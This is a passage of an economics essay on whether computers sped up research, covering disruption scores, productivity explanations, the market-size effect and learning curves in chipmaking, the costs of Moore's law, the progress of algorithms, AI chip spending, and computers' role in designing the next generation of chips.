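Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, *b* is the number that cite both it and its references, and *c* is the number that cite only its references. If 50 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both, and 30 cite only its references, D is 0.3. D ranges from −1 to 1.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruption score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad area of science. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, but they became a smaller share of a much larger literature. Cowen and Southwood describe the same pattern of steady totals and falling averages.

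In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to papers with no references in the database. For such a paper, *b* and *c* are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the highest possible score. Older papers are more likely to have no recorded references, often because the database is incomplete. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains when they exclude papers with no recorded references.

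Even a real decline in scores would be weak evidence about computers. Online search makes older work easier to find and cite, and longer reference lists tend to turn papers of type *a* into type *b*. Computers could therefore lower the scores without making discoveries less original.

### Harder problems

Defenders of computers can accept these figures and argue that research would have slowed even more without computers. Independent evidence suggests that research got harder. Cowen and Southwood report that doctorates take longer, teams are larger, and inventors are older when they make their first invention. The average wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine has grown from 15 to 25 years, perhaps because later discoveries were less obviously important.

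The decline in research productivity can't prove that problems got harder. It would be circular to infer difficulty from the decline and then use that difficulty to explain why computers didn't prevent it. Longer training and larger teams are independent evidence that problems got harder, but they don't show how many more discoveries people would have made if problems had stayed as easy as before.

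Computing may also have replaced other sources of progress that were running out. In *Is progress slowing down?*, Crawford (2020) lists the main inventions of three fifty-year periods. The list for 1870 to 1920 includes electric motors, telephones, cars, aircraft, synthetic plastic and the germ theory of disease. The list for 1920 to 1970 includes antibiotics, nuclear power, jets and television. Since 1970, he finds computers, the internet and genetic engineering, but much less in transport, energy or manufacturing.

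Crawford explains this with S-curves. A technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Long-run growth requires new curves to begin as old ones flatten. If computers were improving quickly while electricity, cars and antibiotics were levelling off, overall progress could keep the same pace or slow down even though computers were contributing a great deal.

On this view, productivity should have grown much faster in industries that used computers heavily. The computer industry itself did grow quickly, but in 2014 Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found little evidence of faster productivity growth after the late 1990s among the manufacturers that used computers most.

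### Decades of reorganisation

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David offered another explanation for the paradox by comparing the computer with the electric motor. In 1900, nearly twenty years after the first commercial power station opened, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners placed machines where the shafts could reach them and often built several storeys to keep the shafts short. Many owners first used electric motors to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

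The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then spread over one floor, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But owners had to build new factories and train people to run them, and few would scrap a working factory to do so. David attributed about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electric motors. In the whole economy, growth in output per hour rose from 1.7% a year between 1890 and 1918 to 2.7% between 1919 and 1929, according to the Federal Reserve.

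David's argument fits the boom of 1996 to 2003 well, since firms had to reorganise their warehouses, shops and back offices around computers. It explains less clearly why the boom ended so soon. But growth after electrification also came in waves, falling to 1.8% in the 1930s and 1940s before reaching its postwar peak, so the recent pickup could be a second wave from computers.

Delay explains much less about research, because the first university computers had measurable effects within ten years. New technologies have also spread faster over time. Cowen and Southwood cite average adoption delays across countries of 130 years for mechanical spindles, 46 for the telegraph and 6 for the internet.

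A delay also can't by itself explain why research productivity kept falling. If every discovery took twenty years to affect the economy, we should compare today's growth with the number of researchers twenty years ago, which was less than half of today's. But the same correction applies to every earlier year, so research productivity would still fall at nearly the same rate. Delays could produce the decline only if they kept getting longer, but adoption has been getting faster.

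### Gains that statisticians miss

Perhaps progress did accelerate and the statistics are wrong. A free online encyclopedia adds nothing directly to measured national output, and statisticians find it hard to value a phone that replaces a camera, a map and a torch. If they record some of the improvement in quality as inflation, they will underestimate growth.

The economist Chad Syverson estimated that the slowdown after 2004 had cost the United States $2.7 trillion in output, about 15% of the total, Cowen and Southwood report. For measurement error to explain that gap, information technology, which made up only 7.7% of the economy in 2004, would have had to produce roughly three times as much as statisticians recorded. Countries with much smaller technology sectors had slowdowns of similar size.

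Estimates of the missing value are far smaller. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh valued free internet services at about $106 billion a year, less than 1% of American output. Output statistics also missed value before computers. For example, the price of penicillin never reflected the lives it saved. Missing value today can therefore explain a slowdown only if the errors have grown.

Total factor productivity also leaves out some of what research contributes to growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts companies' research as capital, alongside machines and buildings, and subtracts its contribution before calculating productivity. Judging by the bureau's capital figures, this lowered measured productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year between 2019 and 2024. Cowen and Southwood point out that a new painkiller that lets people return to work may likewise be counted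 as extra labour.

Counting growth that economists missed would not reverse the decline in research productivity. If recorded growth is 1% a year, true growth would have to be about 41% for researchers to be as productive as in the 1930s by Bloom and colleagues' measure. That 40-point gap is far larger than the half point economists could have missed.

### Tasks that computers cannot do

A bottleneck in the work computers didn't do could explain why research slowed even if computers were very good at what they did. Once a computer does a project's calculations almost instantly, a faster one saves little more time unless people find new uses for it.

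If slow tasks limit research, computers should bring large gains soon after they arrive and smaller ones later. Cowen and Southwood think bureaucracy is one of these slow tasks, and blame it for some of the extra people and paperwork that research now requires. Learning is another, because a student can find a paper in seconds but still needs weeks to understand a difficult one, and there are more papers to understand every year. Longer training is therefore evidence for bottlenecks as well as for harder problems.

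If slow tasks hold research back, computing's share of spending should fall as computers get cheaper, because laboratories will spend the savings on the slow tasks. In the five fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, spending on computing instead rose by orders of magnitude. Weather forecasts also kept improving for 45 years, with no sign that better computers had stopped helping. But these fields depend unusually heavily on computing. In clinical research, by contrast, Dourado's figures show that the cost of trials rose steeply while computing got cheaper.

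The four replies can all be partly true, but each has at least one consequence that the others do not share.

| Reply | What we would expect if it is right | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Problems got harder | More training and larger teams, even where computing is plentiful | Both, though bottlenecks could also lengthen training |
| Reorganisation takes decades | A late rise in productivity growth that lasts | A boom from 1996 to 2003, then a slump and a partial recovery |
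| Statisticians miss the gains | Faster progress in things people can count directly, such as years of life | Slower gains in life expectancy |
| Slow tasks set the pace | A falling share of research spending on computing | Rising spending in five computing-heavy fields |

### A steeper hill or a weaker engine

The reply that problems have become harder is the best supported, but it doesn't show how much computers helped. National figures measure only the pace of research, which could be the same whether computers helped a lot with much harder problems or a little with slightly harder ones.

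The idea production function makes the problem precise. Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year and knowledge by 1%, and that twice the effort produces twice the ideas. There are two ways to explain these numbers:

- **A weak engine:** Computers did nothing. Each 1% of new knowledge then makes the next 1% take 4% more work.
- **A strong engine:** Computers made researchers 2.3% more effective every year, as in the earlier example of a laboratory that spends 5% of its budget on computing. Effective effort grew by 6.3% a year, so each 1% of new knowledge makes the next 1% take 6.3% more work.

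Both cases give the same growth in knowledge and the same fall in measured research productivity. They differ only in what would have happened without computers. Knowledge would still have grown by 1% a year in the first case, but its growth would eventually have fallen to about 0.6% a year (4 ÷ 6.3) in the second.

Even if computers were a strong engine of research, they would raise the annual growth rate of knowledge by only about 0.4 percentage points, and growth would then stay at the new rate without accelerating further. Average growth in US total factor productivity has changed by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points from one period to the next. Oil shocks, recessions and changes in government spending could easily hide an effect of 0.4 points.

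This weakens the third step of the sceptics' argument. A tool can be very useful to researchers without causing an acceleration visible in national statistics. But the record does rule out the boldest claims. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil says, it would have been 32 times as high in 2010 as in 1960. Recorded productivity growth fell over those years, and no plausible error in the statistics could account for the difference.

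To separate the effect of computers from the growing difficulty of research, economists need cases in which problems were equally hard with and without better computers. The study of early university computers comes close, and NOAA's tests of longer calculations come closer. These comparisons show that computers helped in particular cases, but estimating a national total from them would require knowing how hard research became in every other field.

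## How the size of the market drove computer hardware

The case for ranking computers above highways or air conditioning depends on how long computers kept improving. A common explanation for that improvement is the market-size effect, meaning that companies spent heavily on better computers because so many people were going to buy them. If that is right, scientists have much of their equipment because other people wanted computers for spreadsheets and video games. But market size is probably not the whole explanation, since many other products have had huge markets without becoming millions of times cheaper.

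### The price of calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus measured computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper, who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He collected speeds and costs for 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. The inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

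Others have tracked prices since then. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, a web page published in 2015 and later updated, covers the cheapest hardware from about 2011 to 2017. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI, covers the specialized chips that AI companies bought from 2023 to 2025. The table converts all three sets of figures into yearly growth in computing per dollar.

| Period | Growth per year | Years to double | Source |
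|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | about 115 | Nordhaus |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 | Nordhaus |
| 2011–2017 | 15% to 26% | 3 to 5 | AI Impacts |
| 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

The last two rows use chips' theoretical top speeds, whereas Nordhaus used tests of real tasks where he could. His figures for the years before 1945 are rough, and another of his calculations puts growth in that period at about 3% a year, close to that of the whole economy. Either way, a sharp break came around the end of the Second World War, when engineers moved from mechanical calculators to electronic computers.

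Since then, progress has been fast but uneven. It slowed in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and was fastest between 1985 and 1995, as personal computers spread.

Electricity also became cheaper, but much more slowly than computing. Relative to wages, the price of electricity fell by about 6% a year in the fifty years after its introduction, while the price of computing fell by about 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Nordhaus compounds these rates continuously, so over fifty years they would make electricity about 20 times cheaper and computing about 16 billion times cheaper.

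Official statistics show a smaller fall, partly because a computer does more than calculate. Chips improved dramatically, but in late 2005 the processor accounted for only $218 of the $809 cost of a Dell desktop computer. The rest paid for things like the disk drive, the case and assembly, whose prices probably fell more slowly.

### Designed once, sold many times

Suppose a company spends $100 million designing a chip and $10 making each copy. To cover its costs, it must charge $110 per chip if it has a million buyers, but only $11 if it has 100 million.

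A larger market also makes further research worthwhile. If $50 million of research would cut the cost of making each chip by $2, a company that makes a million chips would save only $2 million, so it should turn the project down. A company that makes 100 million chips would save $200 million, which more than covers the cost of the research.

Better and cheaper chips then attract more buyers, whose money pays for the next round of research. This works only if people buy enough extra chips when the price falls. After a 10% price cut, a company must sell about 11% more chips to bring in the same revenue. A household that already has a good refrigerator rarely buys another just because the price falls, but people kept finding new uses for computing, in offices, then at home, then on phones. According to Nordhaus, computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1% of American capital in 1945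 to 2.3% in 2000, even though computing became much cheaper.

The earliest computers were too expensive for a mass market. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2019), they sold at first to a few customers, such as the military and the space programme, that would pay almost any price. Chip makers used the revenue to improve their products, which attracted other industries, and the additional sales paid for more improvements.

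The size of a market therefore depends on both the number of buyers and how much they will pay. A few rich customers can start the cycle, but they may run out of reasons to buy more.

### Evidence from drugs and air conditioners

In 1966 the economist Jacob Schmookler found that industries with larger sales had more inventions. He thought sales mostly caused invention, but a better product also sells more. To show that a larger market causes invention, economists need a market that grows for reasons unrelated to the quality of the product.

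Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found such a case in the American baby boom. As the baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that young people take shrank, and the market for those that middle-aged people take grew. Drug companies had no influence over this and could see it coming decades ahead. They introduced fewer new drugs for the young and more for the middle-aged.

When the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, companies introduced about 4% more new drugs, not counting generic copies. The potential market counts only the number and income of people in each age group, and other data suggest that actual sales rise by about 4% when it grows by 1%. So the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales, as Acemoglu and Linn's model predicts. If companies are free to enter a market, they keep adding research until the last dollar spent on it only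 just pays for itself, so a market twice as large can support about twice as much research.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) later estimated a much weaker effect in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, with a 1% larger expected market leading to 0.23% more new drugs. By that estimate, doubling the market would bring 17% more drugs instead of 100% more, and each new drug would require an extra $2.5 billion in revenue. Both studies support the market-size effect, but their estimates differ so much that, if chips behaved like drugs, a market ten times larger could bring anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times as many new products.

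Buyers can also influence which improvements companies work on. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study of air conditioners sold at Sears, an American department store. Between 1960 and 1980, the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. After energy prices rose, their efficiency improved greatly in the 1980s, while their prices barely fell. Although manufacturers responded to their customers in both periods, air conditioners did not improve a thousandfold in either.

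### Learning from production

A large market also gives factories more practice. A new chip factory throws away many faulty chips at first, and its engineers gradually find the causes. Economists measure the effect of this practice with a learning curve, which shows how much a product's cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of computer memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of total production. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in a company's total production, would cut its costs by almost 90%.

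Irwin and Klenow also found that a company learned three times as much from making another chip itself as from a competitor making one. It learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. So a growing world market helped every chip maker, but helped the largest producers most.

Even so, practice alone can't explain the fall in the price of computing. If cost falls 20% each time total output doubles, a millionfold fall would take about 62 doublings, or more than four billion billion times the original output. Chip makers got most of their gains by replacing each generation with a better one, and much of the learning then had to start again. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that companies lose some knowledge when they move a new process out of the place where their engineers developed it.

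The same study attributes the learning curve to deliberate efforts to raise quality and cut costs, not to volume itself. If so, high sales help mainly by paying for the engineers. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds smaller learning effects in memory chips after accounting for companies making several related products at once, so the 20% figure may be too high.

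It is also difficult to separate the effect of production from the effect of time. The learning curve has the formula

cost = c · Q^(−b)

where Q is the total number produced so far, c is a constant, and b is about 0.32 if each doubling cuts costs by 20%. If Q doubles every year, costs fall by 20% a year. Somebody who ignored production and simply assumed that costs fall by 20% a year would fit the data equally well.

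In 2013 Béla Nagy and three colleagues compared the two approaches using cost and production records for 62 technologies. They used the early part of each record to predict later costs. Predictions based on total production were only slightly better than predictions based on time alone, because production of most of the technologies had grown exponentially. The comparison also can't show whether high production made a product cheap or a falling price raised production.

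### The rising cost of Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues found that the companies behind Moore's law had to work much harder to keep chips improving at a steady rate. They measured research effort as they had for the whole economy, using the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. By 2014, research effort was 18 times what it had been in 1971.

An 18-fold increase in research effort over 43 years is about 7% a year. Moore's law held steady throughout, so research productivity must have fallen at about the same rate. Bloom and colleagues put the decline at 6.8% a year, compounded continuously, which halves productivity about every ten years.

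The result depends on what counts as research on chips. A company such as Samsung also works on other products, and even at Intel the share of patents that concerned semiconductors fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Research productivity fell 8-fold with a narrower definition and 26-fold with a broad one, rather than 18-fold. For Intel alone it fell 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Bloom and colleagues warn that their estimates would exaggerate the decline if they missed more of the research in the early years than in the later ones.

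We can use these numbers to estimate what would have happened if companies had never increased their research. We assume that the work gets harder because chips get denser, not simply because time passes. Under Moore's law, density grows continuously at about 35% a year, so research productivity falls by about 0.2% for each 1% gain in density (6.8 ÷ 35).

If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor density would still have doubled in two years at first, but by 2014 it would have been doubling only about every eight years. Over the whole period, the number of transistors on a chip would have increased about a thousandfold (ten doublings) instead of about three-million-fold (more than twenty-one doublings).

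By this rough estimate, growth in research effort accounts for about half of the doublings. Companies could afford that growth mainly because their sales were growing too. The other half of the doublings would have happened even if research had stayed at its 1971 level, which a much smaller market could support.

### What the physics allowed

Making a chip's parts smaller improves it to an unusual degree. A chip contains an enormous number of copies of a few simple parts. If engineers make each part 30% shorter and 30% narrower, it takes up about half the area, so about twice as many fit in the same space. For several decades, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power. Engineers can't improve cars this way because cars have to be large enough to hold people.

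A growing market can do little for a technology without that advantage, as the history of mechanical calculators shows. According to Nordhaus, manufacturers had made about 8,200 calculating machines by 1900 and about 910,000 by 1920. Companies such as Burroughs were competing to sell faster and more accurate machines, yet the price of a calculation fell slowly for another quarter of a century. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk.

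Electronic computers, by contrast, had few customers in their first decade after 1945, but computing per dollar grew by 57% a year. Engineers had found a technology with far more room to improve, and governments were willing to pay for it.

The slowdown after 2011 also suggests that demand was not enough to keep the price of computing falling quickly. People bought more than a billion smartphones a year for most of 2011 to 2017, so the market for chips had never been larger. But computing per dollar took three to five years to double, according to AI Impacts. In the early 2000s, chip makers had lost one of the main benefits of shrinking transistors, because running the smaller ones much faster would have overheated the chips.

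Physics limited how much chips could improve, and the market determined how much research companies could afford. In 1971 chips still had decades of shrinking ahead of them, but without more buyers companies would have made that progress much more slowly. Better computers also helped engineers design chips, a third cause that is hard to separate from the other two.

### A target for the whole industry

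Moore's law may also have helped cause the progress it describes. A chip maker can't use smaller transistors until other companies have developed the machines and materials to make them. If everyone expects density to double in two years, they can all aim to be ready at the same time. Bloom and colleagues note that people often treat the doubling as a goal for research programmes.

Engineers adjusted the target when the pace of progress changed. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he said the rate had slowed. A shared forecast could help companies avoid waiting for one another, but they still had to pay for the research and make the transistors work.

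Cooperation also helps with research that no single company would pay for. In *Sematech*, a study of a research consortium of American chip makers, Irwin and Klenow (1996) point out that most knowledge about production stays within the company that gains it, but a significant part reaches competitors. A company deciding how much to spend ignores the benefit to its competitors, so the industry may do too little research. Irwin and Klenow say this may justify government support. A large market reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each company still captures only part of the value of its research.

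### Algorithms improved about as fast

Robin Hanson raised a difficulty for any explanation based on the chip industry. He pointed out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that algorithms, the methods programs use to solve problems, seemed to have improved about as fast as hardware. He estimated that the two growth rates differed by well under a factor of two.

In one of his examples, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production planning problem over fifteen years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Over thirty years, hardware made simulations of many objects attracting one another, such as stars in a galaxy, ten million times faster, and software made them a further ten billion times faster.

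It is strange that algorithms have improved as fast as hardware, because people develop the two so differently. Huge companies with expensive factories develop chips. Hanson describes the people who develop algorithms as many small artisans who copy each other and mostly work on their own special problems. Few of them have anything like a chip maker's sales, so if a mass market explains the progress of hardware, something else seems to explain the progress of algorithms.

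Hanson considered four explanations:

- **Digital technology:** Perhaps anything digital improves quickly, because people can reason about it formally. But many digital technologies have improved much more slowly.
- **Software tools:** Both groups use software in their work. However, neither gives better software much of the credit.
- **Algorithms drive hardware:** New algorithms might make each new generation of chips possible. Hanson had not heard chip designers describe it that way.
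- **Hardware drives algorithms:** Researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to try them.

Hanson preferred the last explanation, that office workers and gamers paid for better chips, which programmers then used to find better algorithms. This would leave the market-size effect largely intact. He also suggested that programmers may have already known some of the better algorithms but had no use for them on small computers.

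The simulations of stars illustrate this. The obvious method calculates the pull between every pair of stars, so a million stars need about a trillion calculations. Faster methods treat distant groups of stars as single objects, so the work grows only slightly faster than the number of stars. In a simple case, they are about 100 times faster for a thousand stars and about 50,000 times faster for a million. The same algorithm therefore gives a much larger speedup once the hardware can handle a million stars, and part of what Hanson's sources count as progress in software may have depended on better hardware in this way.

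His examples probably overstate how fast algorithms usually improve. He quotes work in progress by Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, in which hardware and software each contributed about half of the progress in chess, Go and some physics simulations. But Grace chose the simulations because software had improved them.

Processors have stopped getting much faster at doing one step after another, but chips keep getting better at doing many steps at once. If Hanson's explanation is right, algorithms that can use many processors at the same time should keep improving, and others should improve more slowly. His explanation also implies that governments should subsidize hardware research before algorithm research, since better algorithms would follow anyway.

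AI is a useful case to examine because it depends on doing many calculations at once. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of getting a language model to reach a given score on a test fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Computing per dollar from AI chips grew only about 1.5-fold each year, so other causes must have cut the price by a further factor of 3.4 to 6.7 a year. Better algorithms probably account for much of that, though AI companies may also have cut their profit margins.

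This agrees with Hanson's prediction that such algorithms would keep improving, but not with his observation that hardware and software improve at similar rates. AI software is also no longer a field of small producers. The market-size effect now applies directly to the algorithms, because a company trains a language model once and sells its use to millions of people, much as a chip maker spreads the cost of a design over all its customers.

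### Research on other people's chips

Scientists were among the first buyers of computers. Early machines calculated the paths of artillery shells, forecast the weather and helped design atomic weapons. But after computers reached offices and homes, research became a small part of the market, and scientists began to benefit from improvements that other customers had paid for.

A comparison with supercomputers suggests how much the mass market lowered the price of computing. In 2002, IBM listed a supercomputer called Blue Horizon at $50 million. Nordhaus calculates that, for the same computing speed, it cost about 34 times as much as a 2004 Dell personal computer. Two years of falling prices account for a factor of about three, which leaves a roughly tenfold gap. Some of that gap paid for the fast connections that let thousands of processors work on one problem, but much of it probably arose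 because few buyers shared the cost of the design.

The cost-share rule gives a rough estimate of how much this helped research as a whole. Suppose a laboratory spends 5% of its budget on computing, and computing per dollar grew as fast as transistors per chip. A three-millionfold improvement over 43 years would multiply the laboratory's output by about 2.1. The thousandfold improvement we estimated for constant research effort would multiply it by about 1.4. The growth in chip makers' research, paid for mostly by other customers, would then have made the laboratory's output about 50% larger.

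This leaves out anything researchers could do only with much better computers, so the true benefit may be larger. It also assumes that scientists needed the same kind of chip as everyone else, which was mostly true for several decades, when a processor that ran spreadsheets faster usually ran chemistry calculations faster too.

Video games turned out to be even more useful to AI researchers. Drawing a moving scene requires the same simple arithmetic for millions of points at once, and companies developed graphics processors, or GPUs, to do it. Deep learning uses much the same kind of arithmetic, so AI researchers could buy a suitable chip in a shop. No AI laboratory of the time could have afforded to develop one, but gamers had already paid for years of improvements.

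### The market splits up

GPUs do fewer things than ordinary processors, but do them faster. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a 2018 working paper by Thompson and Spanuth, gives deep learning and Bitcoin mining as examples of work that has already moved to such specialized chips. It attributes the breakup of the market to both deep learning and the end of Moore's law.

A specialized chip used to be a poor investment, because ordinary processors would soon catch up. If ordinary processors become 50% faster every year, a specialized chip that is twice as fast loses its lead in less than two years. If they improve by only 8% a year, the lead lasts nine years, so the designer has much longer to recover the cost.

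The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* reports that this greatly reduced the speedup a specialized chip needed to be worth developing. For a use that needed about 83,000 processors, Thompson and Spanuth calculated that the chip had to be 100 times faster in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast by 2008–2013. They also estimate that adapting software to a new chip costs $11 per line, or $11 million for a million-line program. Once people have paid that, they are unlikely to go back to ordinary processors.

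Each customer who switches to specialized chips leaves less money for developing ordinary processors. Those processors then improve more slowly, which gives other customers a reason to switch. In the 2021 version of their argument, Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to divide into a "fast lane" of uses that get powerful specialized chips and a "slow lane" of uses that still depend on ordinary processors.

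This would affect scientists unequally. Researchers whose work resembles AI can use chips that AI companies have paid to improve. The weather program GraphCast, for example, runs on one of these chips. But many conventional simulations need precise numbers, while AI programs work well with much rougher ones, so chip designers now have less reason to improve high-precision calculation. And a field with few researchers may never be a large enough market to justify its own chip.

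### AI companies as the new buyers

AI has quickly created a very large market for specialized chips. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to sales of about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars.

The money did not bring better value straight away. Quarterly spending rose about sevenfold between early 2023 and the middle of 2024, but computing power per dollar hardly increased. Companies were still mostly buying the same chip, Nvidia's H100, and its price fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Computing power per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. A sudden rise in demand mostly raises sales and profits at first, because new chips take years to develop.

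The average improvement over the three years is estimated at 49% a year, and the true figure is probably between 36% and 66%. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but can do about 200 times as much computing, which makes it 37 times better value. Over nine years, that is also about 49% a year. So chips of this type were already improving quickly before the boom in AI spending, and there is no clear sign yet that the boom has made them improve faster.

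The growth continued in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November of that year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as it did the year before, spending must be growing by about 68% a year. At that pace, sales in 2026 would be roughly $330 billion.

For now, AI companies are getting more computing mainly by spending more rather than by paying lower prices. The same is true of training, the stage in which a model learns from data. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year and the cost 3.5-fold. Cheaper computing would explain only the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year.

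Spending on AI chips can't keep growing at 68% a year for long, because annual sales would reach about $2.6 trillion by 2030. When growth slows, chip makers will have less new money for research, while each improvement is likely to need more researchers than the last. Even so, the spending of the mid-2020s will have paid for designs that nobody would have attempted for a smaller market.

Unlike the old market, the new one also has a few enormous customers. Google and Amazon buy so many chips that designing their own saves them money. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This estimate is based on what the TPU costs Google and what customers pay for the GB300, which includes a large profit for Nvidia. Until recently, outsiders could only rent Google's chips, so university laboratories did not get them at Google's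 cost.

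## Whether better computers speed up the design of the next ones

Large markets and favourable physics explain much of the progress in hardware, but engineers also design each generation of chips on computers that use the previous generation. If this feedback loop is strong, better computers are part of the reason computers keep improving. In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to judge how strong the loop is, and people who knew the chip industry disputed his answer.

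### Intel with older or newer computers

*Sustained Strong Recursion* describes two hypothetical changes at the chip maker Intel. In the first, Intel's engineers can use only the kind of computers sold in 1998. In the second, they receive computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they can use the extra speed but can't copy the designs. If Moore's law normally means a doubling every 18 months, how much would each change alter that doubling time?

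If the feedback loop were very strong, the old computers would push Intel back to its 1998 rate of progress, and the new ones would cut the doubling time to 1.8 months until Intel caught up with 2018. Yudkowsky thought both answers were far off, and guessed that the doubling time would be about 19 months with the old computers and 17 with the new ones. He doubted that computer speed was holding back Intel's research, and he supposed that Intel spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited anyone who had to correct him.

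One commenter replied that nobody could design a modern chip on 1998 machines, because engineers have to simulate a chip before they manufacture it, and the simulation needs far more computing power than the chip will have. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers into a cluster. This would cost more, but he expected the cost to remain an insignificant part of Intel's income and progress to be delayed very little. Another commenter thought the real difficulty was manufacturing, since a company that learns to make smaller circuits reliably can probably reuse its old design and still get a faster chip.

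Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, disagreed with both of them. He said that more computing power led to faster progress, probably almost in proportion. For example, a chip's speed depends on its critical paths, the slowest routes a signal must travel in one tick of the clock. A better simulation finds these paths more accurately, so engineers can leave smaller safety margins. The critical paths also change when a design shrinks, so engineers have to simulate it again. Harris doubted that clusters would solve the problem, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once.

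When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Harris guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make Intel's design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he assumed they wouldn't help with manufacturing, where much of the work is physical experiments. Manufacturing determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so under that assumption Moore's law in its strict sense wouldn't speed up. Intel would instead try more radical designs, such as chips with no central clock. Harris called his assumption about manufacturing very conservative, and said that if manufacturing research sped up too, the Moore's law curve would become much steeper.

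The two men were therefore partly estimating different things, since Yudkowsky asked about the pace of Moore's law and Harris was most confident about the pace of design. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics of its chips.

### What chip designers use computers for

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS, was a forecast that chip companies drew up together. ITRS's *Design* (2001) describes several stages of design, and engineers use software in all of them:

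- **System-level design:** Engineers decide what the chip will do and which jobs to leave to software.
- **Logical, circuit and physical design:** Programs turn a written description of the chip into circuits, position the circuits and route the wires between them.
- **Verification:** Engineers simulate the design to find mistakes before anyone manufactures it.
- **Test:** Engineers add features that let the factory check finished chips for faults.

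Verification takes the most people. In 2001, microprocessor teams had twice as many verification engineers as designers. No computer could check every case. A circuit with 128 inputs, each either on or off, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible input combinations, and checking a billion per second would take about 10²² years. Engineers check a selection instead, so a faster computer helps them catch more mistakes but can't ensure that they catch them all.

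In the last step before manufacturing, called tapeout, engineers prepare the patterns for the factory. Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. The circuits are so small that the light blurs them, so software distorts the pattern in advance to make the blurred image come out right. Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues (2009), in *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings*, report that this took 16,000 to 23,000 computing jobs for each complex layer of a chip. Simulation took more than 100,000 jobs a week per chip, for several quarters.

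Intel had 64,000 servers for chip design at the time, 80% of its total. *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the company had more than 464,000 servers in total, and its design engineers ran 308 million jobs a week. Their demand for computing had grown by up to 30% a year since 2009, a rate that compounds to about fiftyfold in fifteen years. Intel met this demand with better servers and several times as many of them.

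Intel's computing capacity for tapeout, the final preparation of a chip design for manufacturing, grew by as much as 631-fold between 2005 and 2024. That is almost as fast as Moore's law, since doubling every two years would give about 720-fold growth over that period.

*The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 blog post, uses this pattern to argue against an explosion. Each generation of chips takes twice as much computing to design as the last, so engineers with computers twice as fast finish in the same time. Faster computers then keep progress steady instead of speeding it up. Harris had made a similar observation at Intel, where design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex.

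### What better design software saved

The ITRS estimated that a chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993. That is a 23-fold improvement in eight years, or nearly 50% a year.

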